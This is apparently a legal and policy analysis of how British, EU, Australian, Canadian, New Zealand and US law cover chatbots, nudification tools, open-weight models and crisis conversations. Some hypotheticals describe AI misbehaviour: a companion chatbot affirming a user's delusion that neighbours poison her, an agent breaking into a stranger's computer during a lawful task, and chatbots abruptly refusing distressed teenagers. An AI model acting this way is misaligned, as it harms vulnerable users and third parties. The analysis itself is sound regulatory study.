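Tool bans work best when the output is always unlawful and anyone can recognise it. Child abuse images nearly meet both conditions. No user has a right to them, apart from narrow exceptions such as police work, and a filter can check the picture itself for them. Intimate images of adults fit less well, because no one can tell from a picture whether the person in it consented. The EU expects a provider whose system is meant for such images to collect proof of consent.

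Finding flaws in software meets neither condition. A bank's security team and a thief may ask a model the same question and receive the same list of weaknesses. The difference is who is asking and what they do next. A test based on purpose would catch a program sold to criminals for breaking into computers. Britain has had an offence of this type for years under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which punishes people who make or supply hacking tools intending that someone will use them to commit an offence. But a reasonable person would not say that a developer supplied a general coding model for breaking into computers, however good at it the model turned out to be.

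The EU's safeguards test looks easier to transfer because it does not depend on the developer's intent, but its requirement that safeguards "reliably prevent" the output would be hard to apply to hacking tools. A legislature could keep the wording and substitute working attack code for intimate images. An image company can block nearly all realistic nudes of real people and lose few honest customers. If a developer blocked every search for software flaws, the people who repair them would lose the tool too. The developer would instead have to check who its users are, limit what each may do and watch for misuse. Lawmakers can require that, but they would be regulating access to a skill rather than banning a product.

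The other test cases fit no better. A companion chatbot's replies to a user in crisis may each be lawful and look harmless, but cause damage over months. The truthful persuader produces nothing unlawful. The agent breaks into a stranger's computer although its user gave it a lawful task and its developer supplied it for lawful tasks. The developer with an unreleased model has not placed anything on the European market. British law is stricter here, since making a generator is an offence even if the maker never supplies it, but only if it is made for the forbidden use.

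### Models that anyone can download

These bans also assume that someone keeps control of the tool. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, gives up that control at release. It can't then monitor how people use their copies, withdraw the model or add a filter.

AlgorithmWatch (2026), a campaign group that supports stronger rules on deepfakes, warned in April that a European ban could go too far for this reason. It argued that developers who take appropriate precautions, and whose systems do not explicitly facilitate sexual deepfakes, should not be liable when other people misuse those systems or break their protections. Otherwise, a volunteer who publishes a general image model would be liable for everything others do with it.

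EU lawmakers accepted part of this. The final preamble requires corrections after misuse only where they are reasonable for the particular system, and it lists open-source release as a factor. But a developer must still plan for foreseeable attempts to get round its safeguards if those attempts require no significant technical modification. Nobody has settled how much modification is significant. People often adapt image models by adding a small file that someone else has trained, which takes minutes and no expertise. If that counts as significant, the original developer escapes liability for the most common method of abuse; otherwise, the developer may be responsible for files it has never seen.

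British law deals more directly with the person who trained the file, because it covers anyone who "makes or adapts" a thing for this use, and a thing can be information in electronic form. The man who runs the file at home commits the separate offence of creating the image, but both people are hard to find.

The original developer's most durable safeguard is one applied to the model before release. An output filter on a website no longer works once people download the model, whereas a model trained without nude images at least has to be retrained before it can produce convincing ones. Honest users of an image generator lose very little when those images are left out. Leaving out knowledge of how to attack programs would make a coding model much less useful, because it needs largely the same knowledge to repair them.

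Other critics think the European ban is too narrow. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to sexual deepfakes, although they found live manipulated images of only eight. Another 22 appeared on "gateway" sites, which put a link to a nudification app beside a politician's portrait or biography. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover those sites and the misuse of open-weight models. Because much of the harm occurs on small, often offshore sites, they would also place duties on app stores, payment firms, web hosts and domain registrars. Those duties could cut off a commercial nudification service's customers and income, but they wouldn't stop someone from using a free model already on their laptop.

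## Which online services the laws regulate, and where chatbots fall

Digital-safety laws cover a product only if it is a kind of service they list, whereas bans on nudification tools depend on what the product makes. A company that runs a chatbot therefore has no duties under digital-safety laws until its product fits one of the listed kinds. The list in Britain's Online Safety Act describes older products. Parliament passed the Act almost a year after ChatGPT came out, but Rei-Anderson (2026), in *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, argues that it mainly reflects concerns from before AI.

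### The three kinds of service in British law

The Act regulates user-to-user services, search services and services that publish pornography.

Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a service counts as user-to-user if its users can encounter each other's content. A sharing function is enough even if nobody uses it, and it doesn't matter how little of the content comes from users. A chatbot app can therefore become a user-to-user service by adding a button that shows a conversation to other users.

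A search service is, or includes, a search engine. The Act's closing part, *Interpretation and final provisions*, defines a search engine as a function for searching more than one website or database. A shop's help bot that searches only the shop's own catalogue is not a search engine.

Providers of both kinds must assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, and must protect children if children are likely to use the service. Publishers of pornography have the lighter duty of running age checks good enough to keep children out. Parliament anticipated that a company's software could produce pornography no user had posted. Under section 79 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, pornography counts as the provider's own if it comes from an automated tool that the provider offers on the service. The age-check duty therefore covers an image generator that makes sexual pictures, but not a chatbot that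 writes only erotic text, because the Act exempts text.

Grok's account on X is a chatbot inside a social network. X is a user-to-user service under the Act, and the sexualised pictures of January 2026 appeared in public posts. Grok itself probably isn't a "user" of X, because a bot counts as one only if the provider does not control it, and X and Grok have the same owner. But the Act also treats content as a user's if the user generated it with an automated tool, which someone who tags Grok and asks for a picture has arguably done.

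Ofcom has been investigating X since 12 January. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), in October it set aside the question of whether X had protected children so that it could concentrate on illegal content. It had found that accounts without age verification could, in some circumstances, open pornography that X meant to restrict to adults, and X fixed the fault. Ofcom has made no finding yet on the illegal images. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

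The second chatbot searches the web, as ChatGPT and Claude do, so it is a search service. This is probably true even if its operator buys search results from another company. The operator could argue otherwise, because the Act does not count a search engine as part of a service if a different company controls the engine. But under the Act, the provider of a search service is whoever controls the operations that let users make requests and that generate the responses, and for a chatbot that is normally the company running it.

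The third is a companion chatbot that answers only from its model, talks to one person at a time and makes no pornography, so it falls into none of the three categories. The private conversation in the test cases is with this kind of chatbot, and the Act does not require the company to consider whether its product might make a user's crisis worse.

If the company adds a group chat, the app becomes a regulated service, although the private conversations are no more dangerous than before. Whether regulation then helps the person in crisis depends on further definitions.

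### Regulated services and unregulated replies

The main safety duties in the *Online Safety Act 2023* concern only particular content on a regulated service. Under section 55, content is user-generated only if a user generated, uploaded or shared it and another user can encounter it through the service.

A chatbot's reply can meet the first requirement, because the person typing the prompt is using an automated tool. It probably doesn't meet the second in a private chat, where only that person can see it. If she posts the reply to the app's public feed, it becomes user-generated content.

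The counterargument relies on the words "may be encountered". If every reply has a share button, another user may encounter any of them, so perhaps all of them count. Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) contains both readings. Its main text puts chatbot images in scope if users *can* share them, while a note describes the covered material as content users have shared with each other. The narrower reading, which covers only content that has been shared, fits the statute better. Parliament stated in its definition of a user-to-user service that actual sharing does not matter as long as the function exists. It put no such statement in section 55, and a court could take the omission as deliberate.

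Section 57 sets the equivalent limits for search. It covers content that people may encounter in search results or by clicking on them, and it defines results as what the search engine presents in response to a user's request. Rei-Anderson, who teaches technology law at Edinburgh Napier University, concludes that the law may regulate what a chatbot finds by searching but does not regulate what it composes from its model. Rei-Anderson also concludes that if the chatbot starts a search on its own, the user may not have made a search request.

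The first of these points seems right but is hard to apply, because one paragraph can mix a fact from a website with advice from the model, and the Act has no method for separating them. The second is less convincing for ordinary questions, because the Act defines searching as searching "by any means", and someone who asks a chatbot for today's flood warnings has asked it to look them up. The second point is stronger when a chatbot runs a dozen searches the user didn't request in the middle of a long task.

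Even if a court rejected all these arguments and held that private replies are regulated content, the duties would fit chatbots badly. A user-to-user service has to assess how easily, quickly and widely content can spread, which is the wrong thing to measure when the audience is one person. It also has to consider its "algorithms". Rei-Anderson finds that the Act uses that word 22 times without defining it, and suspects it refers to the systems that decide what people see in a feed. A strict reading could also do damage, because a company might have to monitor private conversations to find illegal replies, and a site that hosts models for download, such as Hugging Face, might have to examine every model for possible illegality.

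### What Ofcom has told chatbot companies

Ofcom has explained its view in public three times, and its emphasis has changed.

Ofcom published its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* in November 2024, after an American teenager had died following a relationship with a chatbot based on a Game of Thrones character, and after users of a chatbot platform had made "virtual clones" of two dead British girls, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey. The letter mostly lists ways a chatbot could fall within the Online Safety Act, including by offering group chats, letting users share its output, returning live web results or generating pornographic images.

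Ofcom's boldest claim concerned "user chatbots", the characters that members of a site design and offer to other members. It said that a site offering them is a user-to-user service and that any text, image or video such a character creates is user-generated content. Rei-Anderson questions the second point because nobody else sees what the character writes in a private chat.

Ofcom could point to section 55, which treats a bot as a user if it interacts with user-generated content and the provider does not control it. If a character that one member designed counts as a user, its replies are content that one user generates and another encounters. But the character may not meet the condition on control. Although the member wrote its personality, the company runs the model that produces every word and can change or delete the character whenever it likes.

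A clone's name, photograph and description are user-generated content on any reading of the Act, because one member uploaded them and others can see them. It remains uncertain whether the Act also covers what the clone says in private.

Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), an explainer published that December, also described which chatbots fall outside the Act. These chatbots let people interact only with the chatbot itself, do not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. The explainer still referred readers to the 2024 letter for more detail, so Ofcom had not abandoned its earlier view.

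In its statement of 3 February 2026, issued under pressure to act on Grok, Ofcom said that even when the Act covers a chatbot, it does not cover all of the chatbot's content. One-to-one exchanges that involve no search and no sharing are outside the main safety duties, though the pornography rules could apply. The statement does not mention user-made characters. Ofcom said in another document that everything these characters produce is regulated, so companies that host them have seemingly conflicting guidance on private exchanges.

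Under these limits, Ofcom said it was unable to investigate the standalone Grok app's creation of illegal images, but it was considering an investigation into whether xAI's age checks kept children away from lawful pornography on the app. Neither Ofcom nor ministers defended this as a sensible result. DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) acknowledges that two chatbots posing a similar risk can have different protections. On 8 December, the government opened a consultation on how to use its new power to close the gap.

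### ChatGPT as a search engine in the European Union

The European Union has applied an existing law to a chatbot without amending the law. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on the responsibilities of online services. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* reports that the threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). OpenAI had reported 120.4 million less than a year earlier.

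Given these numbers, the dispute was over which category chatbots belong to. Article 3(j) of the DSA defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search, in principle, all websites and returns results in any format. Classifying a chatbot as a search engine required arguing that it met each part of this definition.

ChatGPT could not search websites when it first appeared. Vermeulen and Lemoine, who work at the consultancy AWO, began arguing for ChatGPT's designation in 2023, when OpenAI was about to add web access. OpenAI made their case easier by treating ChatGPT as subject to the general rules for search engines in its transparency reports since 2024.

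The next objection was that ChatGPT writes an answer instead of listing links. Six months before the designation, *Searching for Answers* (Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi, Verfassungsblog, 2026) argued that the definition does not require links, since it allows results "in any format". This is persuasive, especially as ordinary search engines now put AI summaries above their links.

The word "intermediary" is harder to apply to chatbots, because an intermediary carries or stores information from other people, whereas a chatbot composes its own sentences. Schaal and colleagues argued that ChatGPT is nevertheless a hosting service because it stores its users' feedback. That argument is weak, because storing feedback does not turn ChatGPT's next answer into someone else's information. Their better argument is that the Commission had already accepted Google Search and Microsoft Bing as intermediaries,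 and ChatGPT performs the same function for its users. When they wrote, no court had interpreted Article 3(j) for generative AI.

OpenAI said it was preparing to comply with the additional duties, which apply from January 2027. It will have to assess and reduce the serious risks its service creates for society, including risks to elections, public health, minors and mental well-being. It must also pay for independent audits and publish a repository of advertisements. It had announced ads in ChatGPT across Europe only weeks before the designation. Approved researchers will be able to request data to study the risks. Fines can reach 6% of global revenue.

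Most of what people do with ChatGPT involves no search, and it is unsettled whether the duties cover those conversations. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and its decision does not appear to separate search from chat. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messaging, a precedent that favours limiting the duties to search. But Article 34(1) requires a designated company to assess risks from its service and its "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could be one. They add that even a risk assessment limited to search would have to examine how the underlying model is trained and used.

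They are probably right about the last point. The same model writes answers with and without a web search, so an auditor can hardly study how it handles a question about suicide after a search while ignoring how it handles the same question without one. ChatGPT can also switch between the two within a single conversation, sometimes without the user asking. But even if OpenAI has to examine the risks of answers written without a search, it might not have to reduce them. If it made its search answers safer but changed nothing about long conversations without search, the Commission would need the broad reading of Article 34 to object.

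Whether the designation helps the person in the private conversation depends on which product she uses. It might help if she talks to ChatGPT, but not if she uses a companion app with two million European users and no search function, because that app is neither a search engine nor very large. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for chatbots, which do not depend on this classification.

### Three other ways to draw the boundary

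Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 regulates eight classes of service, including social media, app stores and phone operating systems. One class, "designated internet services", is a catch-all that includes general websites and apps. The Australian Government's 2026 consultation paper, *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia*, places many generative AI services in this class, including chatbots and image generators, so a chatbot can be covered without counting as a search engine. The paper proposes a general duty on every provider covered by the Act to maintain effective systems for preventing serious harm, and AI features are among the things those systems would have to make safe.

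The Australian proposal would cover websites whose owners write every page, which British safety duties don't cover. It would also cover companion chatbots that answer only from their models. Village newsletters and hobby sites would be included too, so the scheme depends on demanding little from low-risk services. Obligations would therefore be proportionate, and the minister could exempt whole classes of service. A provider would not be liable for a single harmful item, but frequent harmful items could be evidence of a breach.

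Canada's Bill C-34, which the government introduced on 10 June 2026, would explicitly cover chatbots. It would create a class of "regulated chatbot services", separate from social media and with its own duties. A further class would cover other online services, but only if regulations list their category and they pose a significant risk of harm to children. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) described the bill in mid-June, when it was at first reading and Parliament had not yet debated it. The law firm warned that the government had left most of the detail to later regulations, and that full implementation could take years even if the bill passed quickly.

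A law that names chatbots avoids the argument over whether they count as another kind of service, but it creates a new one over which features are covered. Canada's Bill C-34 excludes search results, so a company might argue that an AI answer at the top of a search page is exempt. In Britain and the EU, by contrast, the ability to search brings many chatbots under the law. Bill C-34 also excludes private messaging features, so whether it covers chatbots inside messaging apps will depend on the final text.

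A New Zealand bill would regulate chatbots according to their primary purpose. The government introduced it on 24 August 2026, ahead of a general election in November and without its coalition partners' support. The bill would keep children under 16 off certain platforms and require those platforms to assess risks to everyone under 18. It covers services where users exchange content and which have features such as endless scrolling or personalised feeds, as well as AI companions, meaning services designed primarily to simulate a social, emotional or personal relationship. It excludes general-purpose chatbots, and the New Zealand National Party's *Online Safety (Minimum Age and Child Safety Risk Assessment) Bill Summary* names ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot as examples.

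A government may want this exclusion because the main effect of being covered is a ban on accounts for under-16s, which would take a homework tool away from every fifteen-year-old. But the test is what a product is mainly for, and people do not always use it that way. ChatGPT is on the excluded list, yet it was the source of the earlier estimate that roughly 490,000 people a week show signs of an acute crisis. The bill does not protect a teenager who confides in ChatGPT every night, even if it has become a companion to her. MinterEllisonRuddWatts' *What the Online Safety Bill means for digital platforms* (2026) also predicts that the two kinds of chatbot will be hard to tell apart. A general assistant that remembers a user's worries and asks about them the next day could be either.

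| Place | How the law sorts services | Chatbot that only answers privately from its model | A new kind of product |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | By function: sharing, searching or publishing pornography | Outside, unless it makes pornographic images, video or audio | Outside until it gains a listed function or ministers extend the Act |
| EU (Digital Services Act) | By existing category, with the strictest duties above 45 million users | Not covered as a search engine | The Commission must fit it into a category, and it must be very large |
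| Australia | By broad class, one of which takes in general websites and apps | Usually inside | Usually inside from its first day |
| Canada (Bill C-34) | By named product, with chatbots as their own class | Inside, subject to regulations | Inside if it counts as a chatbot; otherwise it waits for regulations |
| New Zealand (2026 bill) | By risky features and main purpose | Inside only if designed as a companion | Depends on its features and on what it is mainly for |

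None of the five regimes was designed for a talking toy that chats with a young child by sending her words to a model. If the toy shared nothing with other users and searched nothing, British safety duties would not apply, and neither would the EU's duties for very large services, though product-safety and privacy law would. The toy's online service would probably fall within the Australian class as soon as the toy went on sale. In Canada, the outcome would depend on whether the toy counts as a chatbot service under the bill. In New Zealand, the toy would be covered if its makers called it a friend, but might be excluded if they called it a learning aid, because the bill excludes services that mainly support education.

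The Australian method adapts best to new kinds of service and requires the least foresight from legislators, but it leaves more to the regulator, who must decide which of a vast number of services deserve attention. The Canadian method gives companies clearer instructions, because lawmakers can write duties specifically for chatbots. The British method neither adapts well to chatbots nor gives clear instructions to the companies that run them. It made sense when the danger came from strangers' posts, but it excludes a chatbot's private replies for the same reason it excludes a website's own articles.

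All five methods still depend on there being an online service with users. An agent that breaks into an outsider's computer may be part of a regulated service, but the victim is not a user of that service. A developer testing an unreleased model isn't offering a service to the public.

### The American version of the question

The United States has no federal equivalent of the Online Safety Act, but its courts must also decide whose words a chatbot produces. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". This is why someone defamed on a social network can usually sue the person who wrote the post but not the network. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.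 If OpenAI is partly responsible for creating ChatGPT's replies, it is itself an information content provider, and the protection should not apply.

A chatbot company could argue that its model only rearranges what other people supplied, namely its training text and the user's prompt. That is plausible when a chatbot quotes a web page word for word, since a search engine does much the same when it displays an extract. It is much less plausible when the chatbot invents a criminal record for a real person, because no source contained the accusation and the user did not ask for a false one. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a website loses its protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. A company whose model wrote the defamatory sentence has arguably done so. Justice Neil Gorsuch similarly suggested during the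 Supreme Court's 2023 hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* that AI-generated poetry or polemics would not be protected, though remarks made at a hearing are not binding.

British and American law give companies opposite incentives. A company avoids Britain's main safety duties if its chatbot's words are its own and not a user's, while in America Section 230 protects it from lawsuits if the words are somebody else's. Even without that protection, a claimant would still have to prove defamation, negligence or a defective product. In the private conversation, that would mean proving that the chatbot's replies caused the harm and that the company should have prevented it.

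## What counts as harm: from illegal content to a chatbot's behaviour

The provider of a service covered by a law needs to know which harms to prevent. Legislators can list content, such as posts that encourage suicide, or conduct, such as grooming a child. They can also set a general standard that requires reasonable care against any harm a sensible company would foresee. The choice matters for chatbots because months of conversation can harm someone even if no single reply matches anything on a list.

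### Lists of harmful content

Britain's Online Safety Act takes most of its list of harms from the criminal law. It names "priority offences", including terrorism, child sexual abuse, stalking, fraud and encouraging suicide, and requires providers to take proportionate steps to keep users away from content that amounts to one. This gives companies some certainty, because Parliament has already debated each offence and courts have interpreted many of them.

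But most crimes have a mental element, which is hard to apply to chatbots. Under section 192 of the Act, a provider should treat content as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer that every element of the offence is present, including the mental element. If a bot produced the content, the provider considers the state of mind of whoever can be assumed to control the bot. This works when a fraudster runs the bot. But if a companion chatbot encourages a user to kill herself, the company that controls it did not intend this, and encouraging suicide is a crime only if the encouragement is intentional. The chatbot's reply might therefore not count as illegal content, even if the Act covered private replies.

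The Act's protections for children cover harmful content whether or not it is illegal. This includes content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and a residual category of other content that poses a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children. But the provider is still looking for content, and a chatbot's "you can always talk to me instead" is hard to describe as harmful content.

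Canada's 2024 online harms bill, C-63, had a shorter list of seven categories: sexual abuse of children, intimate images shared without consent, bullying of a child, inducing a child to self-harm, hatred, incitement to violence, and incitement to violent extremism or terrorism. All seven concern what content shows or encourages. C-63 lapsed in January 2025. The newer Bill C-34 would impose duties specific to chatbots.

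Rys Farthing, an online-safety researcher, gave an Australian parliamentary committee a general argument against relying on content lists. The Parliament of Australia's *Complementary and alternate approaches to online safety* quotes her as saying that regulators were examining particular posts and users "rather than looking at how platforms engineer risk". She added that a law could do both. An independent review of Australia's Online Safety Act had recommended a duty to take reasonable steps against foreseeable online harms, and the Australian Government committed to legislating one.

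### Australia's Digital Duty of Care Act

The Australian Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026. Online services must "take appropriate action to ensure a safe online environment" (Information Age, *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions*, 2026). They must also assess their risks in writing every year and identify major design changes that create new harms (Smalley, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, 2026).

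This standard is less general than it looks, because the bill defined a safe environment largely by lists of harms. The bill would protect everyone in Australia from "seriously harmful material and conduct". The Point's *What is the Digital Duty of Care, and will it work?* (2026) gives examples from the bill, including child sexual abuse material, deepfake nudes, revenge porn, and encouragement of violence, self-harm or terrorism. Children would also be protected from pornography, bullying, the promotion of hostile attitudes towards women, and anything else that "may cause serious harm to children".

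That last phrase makes the children's list open-ended, but the list for everyone is closed, as Johnson and Ambrose (2026) pointed out in *Comments to Australia’s Senate Standing Committees on Environment and Communications*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank. A company therefore has to protect adults only from the harms Parliament named, even if other harms are foreseeable.

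In September, the Australian Government published an exposure draft, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), which let the communications minister add to the list for adults any material or conduct that she was satisfied might cause serious harm. The Liberal Party objected in *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form* that this gave politicians sweeping power over lawful speech. The government removed the power, so adding a category now requires an amendment. This protects speech, but it also means the regulator must wait for Parliament if chatbots start harming adults in a way the list doesn't cover.

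The clause on chatbots came from Kate Chaney, an independent MP, and the government accepted it in October. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026) reproduces the wording as the lower house passed it. The clause covers chatbot material or conduct that "simulates emotional intimacy" if it also "encourages or fosters a child's dependence on it in place of human relationships". Because both conditions must be met, the clause may not cover a chatbot that plays a fourteen-year-old's boyfriend but keeps urging her to see her friends. It also may not cover a homework assistant that a lonely child comes to depend on, if the assistant doesn't simulate intimacy. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* notes that the clause does not stop children from using chatbots.

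The wording suits chatbots better than most of the older law does. It applies to behaviour, so a company can't avoid it by calling its product a general assistant, and it can apply even if no single reply is harmful. But someone must show that the child's dependence replaced human relationships, even if the child had few to begin with.

The European Commission proposed a slightly different test in its KIDS Act on 17 September. Companion chatbots that minors can use, and many general ones, would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". A regulator could then act before any child became dependent. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, asks how a provider can test for a harm that may appear only over time. Before release, a provider can test for behaviour likely to cause dependence, such as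 pleading with a child who says goodnight, though it probably can't test for dependence itself.

The government needed the Greens' votes in the Senate, and the Greens obtained higher penalties and a right to sue. *Australia passes online safety law* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the maximum fine was originally A$109 million. Companies can now be fined that amount or up to 5% of global revenue. *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (Stan, 2026) reports that individuals and groups will be able to sue platforms that breach the duty, and that a separate external body will handle complaints more quickly than a court could. The right to sue and the complaints body both directly address Baroness Kidron's complaint in the House of Lords that British families had nobody to turn to.

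Distress alone would probably not be enough for a claim. *Digital duty of care laws* (Taylor, 2026) describes the route as one for "recognised psychological harm" linked to addictive features or harmful content. The duty takes effect in a year, so no court will interpret it before late 2027.

### How many children use chatbots, and what harm is known

The best surveys are American and date from 2025, so they probably understate current use. The Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* found that 64% of teenagers aged 13 to 17 used chatbots and about three in ten did so every day. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, a survey of 1,060 teenagers by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, found that 72% had tried an AI companion. This figure is higher partly because it includes teenagers who had tried one only once. A third had used a companion for social interaction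 or relationships, which is the more useful figure here.

*Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults* (McBain et al., 2025) found that 13% of people aged 12 to 21 had asked AI for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous. About 93% of those users found the advice helpful. The study didn't assess whether the advice was good, but a rule that made chatbots refuse every such conversation would take away something that many young people value.

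Evidence of harm comes mostly from individual cases. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) describes claims that chatbots hosted by Character.AI contributed to several teenagers' suicides and encouraged other teenagers towards violence against their families. Such claims can show how a conversation goes wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens. The advocacy group wants chatbot companies to have a legal duty of care instead of making voluntary promises.

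A larger study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025), points the same way but is not conclusive. It followed 981 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks, and the heaviest users reported more loneliness and emotional dependence. But participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may simply have talked more. The study also didn't include children, and there is not yet a good estimate of how many children chatbots harm or help.

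### What companion rules require in a crisis

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, is much more specific than the Australian Act. It defines a companion chatbot partly by whether the system can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Because this definition depends on what the product can do rather than what its maker designed it for, the law may well cover general assistants.

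Operators can't offer such a chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service such as a hotline. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable measures against sexual content and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that they are not talking to a human. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, operators must report to the state how many crisis referrals they made, which should supply some of the missing data.

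The Cyberspace Administration of China went further in draft measures on human-like AI services, published in December 2025. The draft required providers to assess users' emotions and level of dependence, and to step in when they found extreme distress or addiction. If a user explicitly raised suicide or self-harm, the draft required a person to take over the conversation and the provider to contact a guardian or emergency contact. It also barred providers from designing services with the goal of replacing users' social lives or inducing dependence.

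A hotline number costs a company almost nothing, but the user may ignore it and keep talking to the chatbot. A trained person could do much more, but a large provider would need many of them. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Spending half an hour on each of them every week would take about 15,000 full-time staff. A rule like the Chinese draft's would therefore push a large provider to set a high threshold for when a person takes over, or to let another AI system do most of the sorting.

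The Australian duty, by contrast, leaves the company to work out what "appropriate action" is. This makes it harder to comply with at first, but it stays useful for longer. A provider that met California's requirement with a pop-up could still be in breach in Australia if its own records showed that nobody called the number.

### The private conversation

In the second test case, a companion chatbot agrees night after night with the beliefs of a user in crisis, and she gets worse. For example, she might believe that her neighbours are poisoning her, and the chatbot might say that it understands why she is frightened and that she is right to trust nobody.

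The user never mentions suicide, so she doesn't trigger California's referral requirement. China's draft rules might have helped, because they required the provider to notice extreme emotion as well as explicit statements. Britain's safety duties don't cover private replies like the chatbot's.

In Australia the result depends on her age. If she is fifteen, the replies probably fall within the open-ended category, since they may cause serious harm to a child. The chatbot clause may also apply, because the chatbot is telling her to trust it and nobody else. If she is forty, the clause doesn't apply, and the list for adults covers the replies only if they do something on it, such as encouraging self-harm. Agreeing with a delusion is not among the examples above. This is the Act's clearest gap for chatbots, since an adult's mind can be just as fragile as a child's.

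Coverage alone would not win her the case. She would face the same problem of proof as in an American court, and it would be harder to overcome because she was ill before she opened the app. The chat logs would help because they record every reply. Few claimants against social media companies have had such complete evidence.

### Objections about speech and privacy

Angus Taylor, the Australian opposition leader, called the law "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it, ABC News reports. The US ambassador argued that vaguely defined harms and very large fines will lead platforms to remove lawful speech. Johnson and Ambrose expect children, and possibly everyone, to lose access to useful material on suicide, eating disorders and sexuality. They also think a right to sue will encourage frivolous claims.

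The government has answered part of this criticism by removing the minister's power to add harms and excluding several kinds of material from the duty, including journalism, academic research, entertainment, and public-health or harm-reduction content. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, argued that the law gives Australians more control over what they see because they can turn off feeds selected by a company's algorithm. This is a fair point about feeds, but it doesn't address the objection about vague harms.

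The objection is especially strong for chatbots, because the easiest way for a company to avoid liability for a conversation about self-harm is to end it. A teenager who has just told a chatbot something she has told no one else would then get a refusal and a helpline number. The exclusion for harm-reduction content should protect a leaflet or a health website, but it less clearly protects a reply generated during a conversation. Regulators could reduce the problem by requiring companies to assess abrupt refusals as a risk.

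Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that many American bills merely copy age checks, content limits and bans from social media, and prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. To give children extra protection, a company must know which users are children, and that can mean checking everyone's documents or faces. California avoids this by applying its rules for minors only when the operator knows the user's age, but this gives operators a reason not to find out.

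Detecting dependence is even more intrusive, because a company has to follow one person's conversations over weeks. The Chinese draft's duty to call a guardian could also deter people from admitting suicidal thoughts. Johnson and Ambrose warn that the Australian law could put pressure on encryption. That concern is stronger for messaging apps, where the company can't read what two people write to each other, than for most chatbots, where the company must process every message to reply. The September draft exempted lawful private communications "solely between consenting adults", which doesn't describe a conversation with a machine. The bill did include privacy and cost among the matters to take into account, and the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) examined both.

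### Instructions for breaking into a computer

The September draft also treated any material or conduct that "provides instruction for the commission of a criminal offence" as seriously harmful. The government and Parliament revised the harm definitions before the Act passed, so the draft can't be relied on for current law. The phrase is still a useful test because, on its face, it comes closer than anything else in these laws to covering a dangerous skill.

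Breaking into someone's computer without permission is a crime in Australia. If a user tells a chatbot that he wants to get into a particular hospital's records and it gives him the steps, it has provided instruction for an offence. The wording applies whether or not he goes through with it. The hospital doesn't have to be a customer of the chatbot company, because the draft protected "persons in Australia" and accepted that harm could come from material that no user of the service experienced.

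Suppose the attacker asks only how to exploit a certain flaw in a certain program. The hospital's own security staff may ask the same question, so the answer is instruction for a crime only if the person asking intends one. On a broad reading, the clause would cover most security textbooks, and the exclusion for academic research would not obviously protect a hospital technician. A narrower reading would require the material to present the act as unlawful. Courts would probably prefer that reading, because the broad one would also make a locksmith's manual seriously harmful. But under the narrower reading, an attacker could get an answer that falls outside the clause by not mentioning the hospital.

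The clause also ignored how much the instructions would help. It covered both a guide to stealing a bicycle and a working method for shutting down a power station as instruction for an offence. Severity mattered only at a later stage, because the draft required only what was "reasonably practicable", judged partly by how likely and how bad the harm could be. A regulator could therefore have demanded much more for power stations than for bicycles, such as identity checks for users who want the most advanced help. This is a sensible way to use a duty of care, but it would make the communications regulator responsible for judging how dangerous a model's technical knowledge is.

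British law gives Ofcom fewer grounds to act. The priority offences don't include computer misuse, and other offences count only if the victim is an individual, so an offence against a bank doesn't count. In any case, explaining a security flaw usually isn't a crime.

Even the Australian wording is designed for a model that tells somebody how to commit the offence, but a more capable model can carry out the attack itself.

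## Persuasion that uses no fake and breaks no content rule

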